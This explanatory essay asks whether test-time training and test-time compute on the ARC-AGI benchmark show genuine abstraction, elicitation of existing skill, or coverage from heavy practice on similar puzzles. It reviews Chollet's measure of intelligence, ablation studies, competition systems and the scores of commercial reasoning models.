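# Do test-time training and test-time compute produce real abstraction and generalization?

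## The question, the benchmark and three possible answers

Test-time adaptation is any change an AI system makes to fit the task in front of it, either in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or in its working text. It accounts for much of the progress on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles that François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, meant to be new to every solver. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and the harder ARC-AGI-2 (2025) have static grid puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3 (2026) has interactive games without instructions. In 2024, a method that briefly retrains a model on each puzzle scored 53.5% on withheld ARC-AGI-1 tasks, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that by December 2026, four teams had passed 85% on withheld ARC-AGI-2 tasks and an OpenAI model had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3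 with a special test setup.

Researchers disagree about what these gains show. A system could get the same score on unseen puzzles in any of three ways. It may have worked out rules it did not have before, it may have had the skill all along and failed to show it, or it may have practised on so many similar puzzles that little in the test was new.

### What an ARC task looks like

A static ARC task gives the solver a few demonstration pairs, typically three. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that follows from it by an unstated rule. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to build the matching output from scratch, including its height and width. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours, written here as digits. This invented example is smaller than most real ones:

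```
Demonstration 1          Demonstration 2          Test

2 0 0 5    0 0 2 5       0 3 0 0    0 0 0 0       5 0 0 0
0 0 0 5 -> 0 0 0 5       0 0 0 0 -> 0 3 0 0       5 0 0 4 -> ?
0 0 0 5    0 0 0 5       5 5 5 5    5 5 5 5       5 0 0 0
```

The rule is that the loose cell slides towards the wall of 5s and stops when it touches the wall. In the correct answer, the 4 is in the middle row, next to the left-hand wall. Other rules also fit the demonstrations. For example, "If the wall is on the right, slide right; if it is at the bottom, slide down" reproduces both outputs but gives no answer for a wall on the left.

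An answer earns credit only if every cell is right. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) allowed three attempts per test input, but the current rules allow two (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

The puzzles should require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, a small set of assumptions that people have from birth or acquire in early childhood. These assumptions are that objects hold together and affect each other by contact, that agents pursue goals, that small quantities can be counted and compared, and that shapes have insides, outsides and symmetries. The puzzles should not require language or cultural symbols. This is meant to give humans and machines roughly the same starting knowledge, though Chollet conceded that the exact list of innate assumptions is an open problem.

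It also matters who has seen the tasks. The original dataset had 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 200 private ones. ARC-AGI-2 has a public training set, which Chollet and colleagues put at 400 tasks and the third-party guide *Navigating ARC-AGI* at about 1,000, plus three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each:

- The public set is open to everyone, so a score on it says little about novelty.
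- The semi-private set is unpublished, but testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to the company's servers, and some could leak.
- The private set stays inside the offline competition, where no outside company sees it.

Secrecy rules out memorised answers. It does not rule out a hidden task that closely resembles a published one.

### Why a high score is not enough

Chollet's 2019 paper defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much skill a system gains at tasks that demand generalization, relative to the knowledge it started with and the experience it needed. Each task contributes, in schematic form,

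$$\text{expected value of}\quad \frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

and the measure averages these contributions over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much each task matters.

Chollet makes the terms exact with algorithmic complexity. Write $H(s)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces $s$, and $H(s\mid t)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces $s$ when it has $t$ to work from. Let $S$ be the shortest program that solves the task, $I_0$ the system before it sees the task, and $D$ the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. Then

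$$\text{priors}=\frac{H(S)-H(S\mid I_0)}{H(S)},\qquad \text{generalization difficulty}=\frac{H(S\mid D,\,I_0)}{H(S)}.$$

Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains. Generalization difficulty is the share still missing once the system has a program that fits the examples. Experience is the total relevant new information that the system takes in across all training steps.

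If a system starts with a complete solver for the task, $H(S\mid I_0)$ is close to zero, so priors are close to 1 and generalization difficulty is close to 0. The task then adds almost nothing to the measure, even if the system scores perfectly. This formalizes Chollet's complaint that unlimited priors or training data let developers "buy" skill.

An ARC score measures only the skill term. The benchmark is supposed to hold the other terms steady by using unfamiliar tasks, few examples and a declared list of priors. In his guidelines, Chollet also warns against tasks for which developers can generate new data at will, since they could then give their systems unlimited practice. He admitted that ARC had no measure of its generalization difficulty, and that overlap between tasks might allow shortcuts.

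Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task as a measure of efficiency. This is useful, but it differs from the formula because it covers spending during the test and leaves out how much the system practised beforehand.

The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it accepts that efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence. Even if that objection is right, the dispute over ARC remains, because it is about whether systems acquire skills at all during the test, whatever we call that ability.

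### Changing the weights and changing the text

Test-time training briefly updates a model's weights on data made from the test task itself, and usually discards the update afterwards. Test-time compute keeps the weights fixed and uses more computation to produce an answer, either by sampling many attempts or by reasoning at length. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to do the latter, writing out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The amount of computation varies enormously. Chollet and colleagues report that on one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. They call both kinds of adaptation "refinement loops", in which a feedback signal guides repeated improvements to a candidate answer, program or set of weights.

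Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) coined the name "test-time training" in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) traces the idea to "local learning", an older method that trains a small model on the nearest neighbours of each test input. Sun and colleagues wanted image classifiers to handle pictures unlike their training data, such as noisy or blurred ones. Their network has a shared lower part with parameters $\theta_e$ and two branches above it. One branch, $\theta_m$, classifies the object, and the other, $\theta_s$, predicts whether the image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The rotation task needs no human labels because the computer applies the rotation.

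The researchers first train both branches together. When a test image $x$ arrives, they make randomly cropped and flipped copies of it and take ten small training steps on the rotation exercise alone, adjusting the shared part to reduce the rotation loss $\ell_s$:

$$\theta_e^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta_e}\ \ell_s(x;\theta_s,\theta_e)$$

The object branch then classifies $x$ using $\theta_e^{*}$. After that the system throws $\theta_e^{*}$ away and begins the next image from the original parameters.

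The gains were uneven. On CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected version of a standard image test, error fell from 16.7% for the jointly trained network without the update to 15.9% with it. On a set of video frames, accuracy on dogs rose from 15.5% to 21.6%, while accuracy on airplanes stayed at 70.2%. Many airplane frames had black margins that revealed the rotation, and a plane in open sky often looks plausible at any angle. Sun and colleagues also proved, for a simple class of models, that a small enough update helps whenever the rotation exercise and the main task change the shared parameters in sufficiently similar directions. In their deep networks, the degree of similarity had a correlation of 0.93 with the size of the improvement across 75 test sets.

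ARC's demonstration pairs include their answers, so a developer can train a model directly on examples of the puzzle's rule instead of on a substitute task. Chollet and colleagues describe the resulting weights as representing a program that solves that one puzzle.

### Does a discarded update count as learning?

The best case for "no" starts with the fact that test-time training keeps nothing it learns from a test image. Sun and colleagues note that if an old test image turns up again, it goes through test-time training again, so a system like that could meet the same puzzle a thousand times and need the full computation every time. The adapted model also doesn't have to generalize to other data from the new setting. According to *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, it can "overfit" to the one image it trains on, because that is also the image it has to classify. In the rotation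 method, the branch that names objects never changes, so the training helps the network recognize a dog in a noisy image but does not teach it to name a new animal.

The best argument for "yes" is that acquiring a skill and retaining it are separate achievements. Someone who solves a puzzle and forgets the solution a week later has still solved it. Chollet's formalism also separates the two. For simplicity, it resets the system to a blank state before each new task and measures only how well the resulting program handles new inputs. It gives a network's training procedure as an example of an intelligent system, and the trained network as the program it produces. The updates also don't have to be discarded. In an online version of their method, Sun and colleagues kept each update for the next image, and accuracy on corrupted images was still rising near the end of a stream of 50,000. They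 describe their work as a step towards a paradigm in which "much of the learning happens after a model is deployed".

The "yes" case is stronger for ARC. The overfitting argument assumes that the system trains on the same sample it is tested on. In an ARC puzzle, the system trains on the demonstrations but has to answer for a different grid, and a model that only fitted the demonstrations could easily fail the sliding puzzle above. So a temporary update can be learning in the sense that matters here. Whether a given update is learning depends on whether it added a rule the model lacked or nudged the model towards one it already had.

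### Three readings of the gains

The **skill acquisition** reading is that the system forms a rule it did not already have from the few examples it is given. The ARC Prize Foundation leans toward this reading when it credits reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle problems that their training did not prepare them for. Its evidence is that language models without test-time adaptation still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, despite years of growth in size and training data. This shows that adaptation matters, but not what it does.

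On the **elicitation** reading, adaptation only makes an existing ability more likely to show. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a plausible example. OpenAI changed the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and may do during a test, so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The model was the same, so the official score had understated what it could do. But a player needs memory to learn a game's rules during play, so Sol may have solved the extra levels because the harness no longer interrupted its learning.

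The **coverage** answer is that training on very many similar tasks left the test tasks close to familiar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how this could happen without anyone seeing a hidden task. A developer asks a model to invent ARC-like puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats the process, perhaps for millions of puzzles. If the hidden tasks resemble the public ones, this much practice on similar puzzles reduces or removes the need to adapt at test time. The foundation believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or design.

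The readings lead to different expectations:

| | Puzzles unlike those in training | Training without ARC-like puzzles | Rules the system states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill acquisition | Adaptation still helps, if the demonstrations pin down the rule | Scores may fall, but adaptation still adds a good deal | The rule is the intended one and works on fresh grids |
| Elicitation | Adaptation helps only where the unadapted model sometimes succeeds | Little changes, if the ability came from general training | The unadapted model can already state or use the rule some of the time |
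| Coverage | Scores drop steeply with distance from the practised puzzles | Scores collapse, and adaptation does not restore them | Rules are sound for familiar kinds of puzzle and unreliable or superficial elsewhere |

None of these tests is conclusive. A system that has practiced on many similar puzzles can state a correct rule, so a good explanation is weak evidence of abstraction unless the puzzle was unfamiliar. The usual check for elicitation is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If the unadapted model succeeds once in a thousand samples, adaptation may only have made a rare success common. But the rare success could also be luck. In the sliding puzzle, a guesser who knew only that the 4 must move would have eight empty cells to choose from, and would almost certainly pick the right one at least once in a thousand tries.

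More than one reading can be true at once, since coverage concerns where an ability came from and elicitation concerns what adaptation does with it. Chollet's formula does not separate these two, because it counts any information in the initial system as a prior, even if the system could not have produced the solution unaided. A hidden skill and a heavily practised one therefore both make priors large. Skill acquisition is also a matter of degree. A model might know from practice that ARC objects slide until they hit something, but learn that the wall sets the direction only from the demonstrations. The mix of earlier knowledge and new learning may differ between a small open model retrained on each puzzle and a commercial model reasoning at length, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

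## Experiments on methods that can be taken apart

Outside researchers can remove part of an open method and measure how the score changes, which they cannot do with a commercial model. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) did this for test-time training on ARC-AGI-1 in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*.

### Retraining a model on one puzzle

The researchers, who were at MIT, first fine-tuned Llama models (open language models from Meta) with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters on synthetic ARC-like puzzles. Some of these were new examples of the 400 public training tasks, which a set of programs called RE-ARC can produce without limit. Others came from 6,426 new puzzle generators that GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote. The fine-tuning tasks were distinct from the test tasks.

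A test puzzle has only a few demonstration pairs, so the system turns them into many small exercises. It hides the output of one pair, shows the other pairs as examples, and trains the model to produce the hidden output. It does this for each pair in turn and for different orders of the remaining pairs. It also rotates or reflects every grid in an exercise in the same way, which gives a new exercise with an equivalent rule. With $K$ demonstrations and $T$ transformations (counting "no change" as one of them), the number of exercises is

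$$K\times (K-1)!\times T.$$

With three choices of which demonstration to hold out, two orders for the remaining pairs and the eight symmetries of a square, a puzzle gives 3 × 2 × 8 = 48 exercises. The real system used 20 transformations, including shifts and enlargements. It also shuffled colours and stopped at 250 exercises per puzzle.

The transformations can supply information that the demonstrations lack. In the sliding puzzle from the previous section, only the test has a wall on the left. Mirroring the first demonstration produces the missing case:

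```
Demonstration 1, mirrored        Test

5 0 0 2    5 2 0 0               5 0 0 0
5 0 0 0 -> 5 0 0 0               5 0 0 4 -> ?
5 0 0 0    5 0 0 0               5 0 0 0
```

The narrow rule that covers only walls on the right and at the bottom gives no answer here, so the exercise pushes the model towards the intended rule. But the researchers supplied the assumption that a mirrored ARC puzzle is still a sensible one.

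Next, the system takes a small number of training steps. It freezes the original weights and adjusts a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that it makes for this puzzle alone. For an exercise with $n$ example pairs $(x_k,y_k)$, a new input $x^{*}$ and a hidden output $y^{*}$, training minimizes

$$-\log p(y^{*}\mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_n,y_n,x^{*})-\sum_{k=2}^{n}\log p(y_k\mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_{k-1},y_{k-1},x_k).$$

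The first term rewards the model for predicting the hidden output correctly. The sum rewards it for predicting each example's output from the examples before it. It starts at 2 because the first example has no earlier examples from which to infer a rule.

The adapted model then answers several rotated and reflected versions of the puzzle, and the system returns the answers to the original orientation. The three most common answers for each version go into a second vote, which picks the two answers to submit.

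### "Genuine learning" and the ablations

In MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning* (2025), Ekin Akyürek called test-time training "genuine learning" and said that models can't do it on their own after release. Mehul Damani said more cautiously that an update "might develop a new skill in the model".

The team's ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method at a time, give some way of checking this. They used the 1-billion-parameter model and 80 public evaluation tasks:

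| Version of the method | Tasks solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model without test-time training | 5 |
| No rotations, reflections or other transformations | 13 |
| Plain input-output pairs instead of hold-one-out exercises | 18 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| No training on the example outputs | 26 |
| Full method | 29 |

The shared adapter is the most useful comparison for Akyürek's claim. One adapter trained on all the puzzles solved seven fewer than a separate adapter for each puzzle. If the updates only made the model better at ARC in general, the shared adapter should have done about as well, so each update seems to contain something specific to its puzzle. However, Akyürek and colleagues also suggest that the puzzles interfere with each other during shared training because they all look alike.

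The plain-pairs result is harder to interpret. If the update simply stored the puzzle's rule in the weights, training on plain pairs should work reasonably well, yet 11 of the 29 solutions were lost. Perhaps much of the benefit comes from making the model better at inferring a rule from the examples in its prompt, which is closer to elicitation. Or the model may just have performed poorly because its earlier training had not used the plain-pair format.

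Removing the transformations reduced the number of solved tasks the most, by 16. In Chollet's terms, that part of the gain depends on priors that the researchers supplied. The model therefore learned much less from the demonstrations alone than the headline gain suggests. This doesn't rule out learning, since people also bring a sense of symmetry to these puzzles.

The study lacks the control that would best separate learning from elicitation: sampling the fine-tuned model hundreds of times per puzzle, before the puzzle-specific update, to check whether it could already produce the correct answers. "Genuine learning" is therefore a fair description of the update, but the ablations don't establish that the update created a rule the model didn't already have.

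The sixfold gain also came from the small model on the 80-task subset. On the full public evaluation set, test-time training and voting together raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 18.3% to 47.1%, a factor of about two and a half. The same procedure reached 53.0% with a model from another project, BARC, that was trained on a different collection of synthetic puzzles. Adding BARC's program-writing system brought the score to 61.9%, close to the human average of 60.2%.

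That combined system scored 47.5% on the semi-private set. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden tasks differ more from the training data than the public ones do, and coverage predicts a drop in that case. They also acknowledge that they tuned settings on 80 of the public tasks and that Llama's pretraining data may have included public tasks. Either would inflate the public score without being much evidence of how adaptation works.

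BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks, is a cleaner test in one respect, because the researchers did no preliminary fine-tuning on similar tasks. Given ten examples of each task, the model scored 50.5% with the examples in the prompt and 57.8% with test-time training. Test-time training therefore helps even without preliminary fine-tuning on ARC-like puzzles, as would be expected from either skill acquisition or elicitation.

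The gains on BIG-Bench Hard were uneven. Accuracy on evaluating Boolean expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. The largest gain was on Dyck languages, where the model has to close a sequence of brackets correctly. Training data contains many brackets, so the model could well have been using a skill it already had more reliably. The benchmark is also public, so Llama may have been trained on it.

### The competition teams' case for retraining

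Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, of the competition team MindsAI, argued for test-time training in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* (2025). They consider deep learning the best available method for forming new abstractions, so they think a system should keep using it when it faces an unfamiliar puzzle. They count the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, as part of the reasoning system. They report that voting over transformed versions of a puzzle raised accuracy by up to 260%, and retraining on each puzzle by up to a further 300%.

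MindsAI had the highest score in the 2024 competition, 55.5% on the private set. The team was ineligible for a prize because it did not release its code, according to the benchmark paper *ARC-AGI-2*. The ARChitects took first place with 53.5%.

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes how the ARChitects' system worked. It retrained a language model on each puzzle's demonstrations, then built candidate grids piece by piece, dropping any whose probability fell below a cut-off. To choose among the remaining candidates, it rotated and reflected the puzzle and checked the probability the model gave each answer in every version. A correct answer should be probable in all of them, whereas mistakes often depend on how the model reads the grid.

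These private scores show that retraining works on puzzles whose answers nobody could have memorized. They are less informative about coverage, because the highest-scoring teams of 2024 also trained on generated tasks beforehand. A year later, the ARChitects brought a refined version of the same approach to ARC-AGI-2 and reached 16.94% on the competition's public leaderboard. They decided this wasn't enough and switched to a different kind of model. The drop from 53.5% is consistent with the coverage explanation, but ARC-AGI-2 is also deliberately harder, so a system that learns rules could have dropped too.

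### Sampling programs without changing weights

In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (June 2024), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research used a different method, which left the model's weights unchanged. Greenblatt prompted GPT-4o to write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, about 8,000 in the main version, then ran them on the demonstrations and kept those that reproduced all the outputs. GPT-4o also revised some of the failed programs after seeing their outputs.

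The verified scores were 42% on the public evaluation set and 43% on the semi-private one, showing no sign of a drop on hidden tasks. Accuracy rose by roughly three percentage points each time the number of samples doubled.

Simple probability explains why so many samples help. If a model writes a correct program with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

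For $p=1/1{,}000$ and $n=8{,}000$, this probability is above 99.9%. For $p=1/10{,}000$ and the same $n$, it is about 55%. We would expect a steady gain from each doubling of $n$ if puzzles vary enormously in difficulty, with similar numbers of puzzles at each order of magnitude of $p$.

This looks like elicitation almost by definition, since the fixed model could already write the program some of the time. The successes are not the lucky guesses that weaken pass@k as evidence, because a program must reproduce every demonstration before it is used on the test. A program that does so can still be wrong, as one for the narrow sliding rule would be.

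Greenblatt and Chollet interpreted the result differently. Chollet had argued that language models mostly retrieve stored patterns and cannot work out programs for new problems at test time. Greenblatt replied that a model has to understand a good deal about a new puzzle to find a working program in a few thousand attempts, and he blamed many failures on GPT-4o's poor vision and coding mistakes. Chollet welcomed the result but saw it as support for an approach he already favoured, in which a neural network proposes programs and a conventional search tests them.

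They disagree mainly about what counts as part of the system. GPT-4o rarely solved these puzzles alone, but it solved over 40% of them with a Python interpreter and 8,000 tries. For the three readings, whether the model or the search deserves the credit matters less than whether the successful programs were new to GPT-4o, and we can't tell that from the scores.

Later systems kept the weights fixed and improved the search. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a method by Jeremy Berman that evolves written instructions instead of Python code. With xAI's Grok-4, the method scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

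### Small networks with little or no prior training

It is hard to know what a large language model learned in pretraining. Small networks trained from scratch remove much of this uncertainty. In 2025, the company Sapient Intelligence introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters and scored about 40% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Its designers attributed this score to the model's brain-inspired structure, which has one slow and one fast module.

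HRM scored 32% on the semi-private ARC-AGI set. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize tested which of the model's components mattered and found that an ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well. The outer loop, which feeds the network's answer back in for repeated correction, contributed more than HRM's architecture did.

HRM normally trains on the demonstrations of the evaluation puzzles and on other ARC-like puzzles. In the most relevant ablation, ARC Prize removed the other puzzles, and the score fell from 41% to 31%, about three-quarters of its original value. ARC Prize described this as memorizing solutions to the specific evaluation tasks, but the network never saw the test answers, so it must have applied something it learned from each puzzle's demonstrations to a new grid.

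HRM is also unusual in that it receives only the test grid and a label identifying the puzzle when it answers, not the demonstrations. Any information it has about the puzzle's rule must therefore be in weights trained on the demonstrations. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simpler successor with 7 million parameters, works the same way. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and, as Nguyen and Trinh report, 7.8% on the public ARC-AGI-2 set. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that replacing the correct label with a blank or random one reduces TRM's accuracy to zero.

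This is some of the best evidence for skill acquisition, at least in a modest form, because a label the network has never trained on cannot bring out a hidden ability. Coverage may still account for part of the score, because the network learns many puzzles together and they share ideas. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer in much the same way and got 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde says every concept needed in the evaluation set also appears in the training set. If so, these networks may be learning new combinations of familiar concepts.

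CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu published in 2025, trains a separate 76,000-parameter network for each puzzle, starting from random weights and using only that puzzle. Training searches for the shortest description of the grids, on the theory that a compact description has to capture the rule. The method solved 20% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks.

The network had no pretraining and was trained on no other puzzles, so neither elicitation of a trained skill nor coverage can explain this 20%. Its priors are in its design, which has built-in ways of handling symmetry, colour and direction. A system without a neural network supports a similar conclusion. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used hand-written pattern-matchers to guide a search for short programs and scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2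 set.

Both results give a lower bound on what adaptation can achieve without practice on similar puzzles. That bound is well above zero but far below the best scores. Something else has to account for the difference, and extensive practice is an obvious candidate.

### Synthetic practice and the ARC-AGI-2 competitions

NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, won the 2025 competition with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. Chollet and colleagues put the cost at $0.20 per task. Following the ARChitects' design, NVARC first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 3.26 million samples, many of them variants of synthetic puzzles, and then retrained it on each test puzzle. Other entrants also relied on large amounts of synthetic data. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a much smaller model trained on more than 2.3 million generated tasks.

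A larger quantity of synthetic practice doesn't seem to be enough on its own to improve results. Nguyen and Trinh continued training NVARC's released model and tested it on the semi-private tasks. Training on another 1,920 real ARC task records raised the average score from 28.96% to 31.72%. When they added 95,993 synthetic tasks built from 12,000 distinct rules, the model scored 28.61%. Scores from repeated runs of an identical set-up had a standard deviation of about two points, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the synthetic tasks brought no visible benefit.

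Those tasks looked different from ARC puzzles. Their grids were about twice as large, and the output had the same shape as the input in only 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. Akyürek and colleagues had found something similar on a smaller scale: their results after test-time training improved when they left out puzzles written by language models. A general ability to infer rules should benefit from practice on a wide variety of rules, so if practice helps only when it resembles the test, that favours coverage as the explanation. However, NVARC's model had already trained on millions of samples and may have had little left to gain from any generic training.

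Nguyen and Trinh also achieved larger gains that owed little to training data. They raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, from 26.81% to 44.03% within the competition's time limit. Most of the increase came from managing its computation better, for example by giving every puzzle one long attempt before starting any second attempts, and by having the model write a program that a computer could check against the demonstrations. The original model had already scored about 42% without a time limit, so the improvement came mostly from eliciting an ability the model already had but could not fully use in the time allowed. Their best score was 56.67%, with a larger reasoning model and a program-checking tool.

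Scores in the competition results of 4 December 2026 were much higher. Four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That model could not have drawn on a large language model's pretraining, though it may have been trained on synthetic puzzles.

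Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but does not say how much each contributed or describe Chen's training data. The 91.25% score shows that an offline system can solve nearly all of the hidden puzzles, but it does not yet support any of the three readings over the others. The winning code is open source, so other researchers can test the readings by removing the synthetic puzzles and the test-time updates separately and rerunning it.

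## Scores of commercial reasoning models on withheld tasks

Outsiders can test a commercial model only by giving it tasks it should not have seen, varying how much it computes, and changing the software around it. ARC Prize has done this since 2024. Scores are now so high that the dispute is mostly about what the models were trained on.

### The o3 result of December 2024

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had not yet released, scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks with six samples per task. With 1,024 samples per task, which took about 172 times as much computation, o3 scored 87.5%. GPT-4o had scored 5% that year.

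The extra computation roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. A factor of 172 is a little over seven doublings, so each doubling raised the score by about 1.6 percentage points. Greenblatt gained about three points per doubling by sampling programs from GPT-4o, but started from a much lower score, where more easy puzzles remained unsolved.

Chollet, who wrote the ARC Prize post, read the result as "novel task adaptation". He still thought ordinary language models only retrieve stored programs, but he thought o3 could combine parts of them into a new program. He guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, each serving as a program written in ordinary language, and that some kind of evaluator model guided the search. This is the skill-acquisition reading, with recombination as the mechanism. OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 worked, and Chollet said he was speculating.

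He also wrote that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced these results. That is probably true of o3's 75.7%, but comparing it with the 5% baseline overstates the gain. Greenblatt's program sampling had already reached 43% with GPT-4o on the semi-private set, so o3 improved on that result by about 33 points, rather than the 71 points measured from the baseline.

On the 400 public evaluation tasks, o3 scored 82.8% and 91.5% at the two settings, seven and four points higher than on the withheld tasks. With only 100 withheld tasks, chance alone could produce differences of about that size, so they are weak evidence that o3 had memorised the public answers.

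### Had o3 taken the test cold?

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training set, which would be about 300 puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) later gave the figure as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which is vaguer and could mean more puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training when it announced the scores.

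Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI hype, objected that listeners to the announcement could have thought o3 took the test as a person would, with a few sample items and no earlier practice. The usual reply is that the training set is meant to be trained on. Chollet and colleagues describe it as a way to show the format and let a system learn the Core Knowledge priors. That answers any charge of cheating, but not Marcus's point about the comparison with people, who solve the puzzles without practising on 300 others.

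According to OpenAI, the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, with less test-time compute available and no direct training on ARC, though some of the public data had probably reached its training set indirectly. It scored 41% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks at low effort and 53% at medium effort. So a reasoning model without deliberate ARC training could score far above the 5% that GPT-4o reached unaided. We can't say how much of the drop from the earlier model's 75.7% came from the missing training, because the model and the compute changed too.

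At high effort, the released o3 answered 37 of the 100 tasks, and 82% of those answers were correct. ARC Prize left the 82% off its leaderboard because answers to the easier tasks tended to come back first.

Marcus also complained in 2024 that nobody outside OpenAI had tested o3's robustness across different kinds of problem. ARC Prize had tested it, but only on one kind. Marcus and Chollet agreed that o3 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI). Chollet pointed out that it still failed some very easy puzzles.

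The cost of the result was also uncertain. ARC Prize had to estimate it using the prices of other OpenAI models, and it changed the price it used twice. The cheaper setting used about 335,000 tokens per task, which cost about $200 at o1-pro's price, adopted in March 2025. At o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, adopted in December 2025, the cheaper setting cost about $27 per task and the expensive one $4,560. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task. The token counts are a better guide to o3's efficiency than the dollar figures, since they didn't depend on which price ARC Prize chose.

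### Did the gain carry over to ARC-AGI-2?

Before ARC-AGI-2 came out, Chollet predicted that o3 might score below 30% on it, even at high compute. The released o3 scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium.

The fall from 53% to 2.9%, like the ARChitects' drop between the two benchmarks, fits the coverage explanation but may only reflect harder puzzles. People take about 300 seconds to solve one of the new puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

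Scores then rose quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 31% in late 2025 at $0.81 per task. The company Poetiq raised the model's score to 54%, at $31 per task, with a harness that had it repeatedly check and revise its answers. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 85% for $1.87 per task.

GPT-5.5's high score on ARC-AGI-2 may not be evidence of deeper generalization, even if o3's low score was evidence of shallow generalization. The benchmark's public tasks came out in March 2025, so every model trained after that could have been trained on them or on puzzles generated to resemble them, whereas o3 had almost no prior exposure to the new set.

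### The evidence for coverage

Chollet and colleagues think this kind of practice did help. They cite a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The model had received the grids as digits, and ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, yet the model named the colours ARC uses for 3 and 6.

This is strong evidence that Gemini 3 had trained on ARC puzzles or text about them and recognized the format from the digits alone, but much weaker evidence that a hidden puzzle was familiar. A person who had read a lot about ARC would also know that 3 is green but would still have to work out each puzzle's rule.

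The larger claim, that practice on millions of generated puzzles could replace adaptation at test time, rests on an argument about what is possible. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much such practice raised the scores. Measuring it would require training two models that are identical except that only one saw ARC-like puzzles, then testing both on the hidden set, and the commercial scores don't include that comparison.

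Chollet came to give much less credit to what reasoning models do during a test. In December 2024 he wrote that o3 fixed language models' inability to recombine knowledge at test time. In January 2026 he and his colleagues wrote that the reasoning of frontier models was "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", and that human reasoning was not. The two statements are compatible, because a model may build new combinations and still need training to supply the parts.

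### Games without instructions

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 partly to make that kind of practice less useful. Each task is a small turn-based game on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones.

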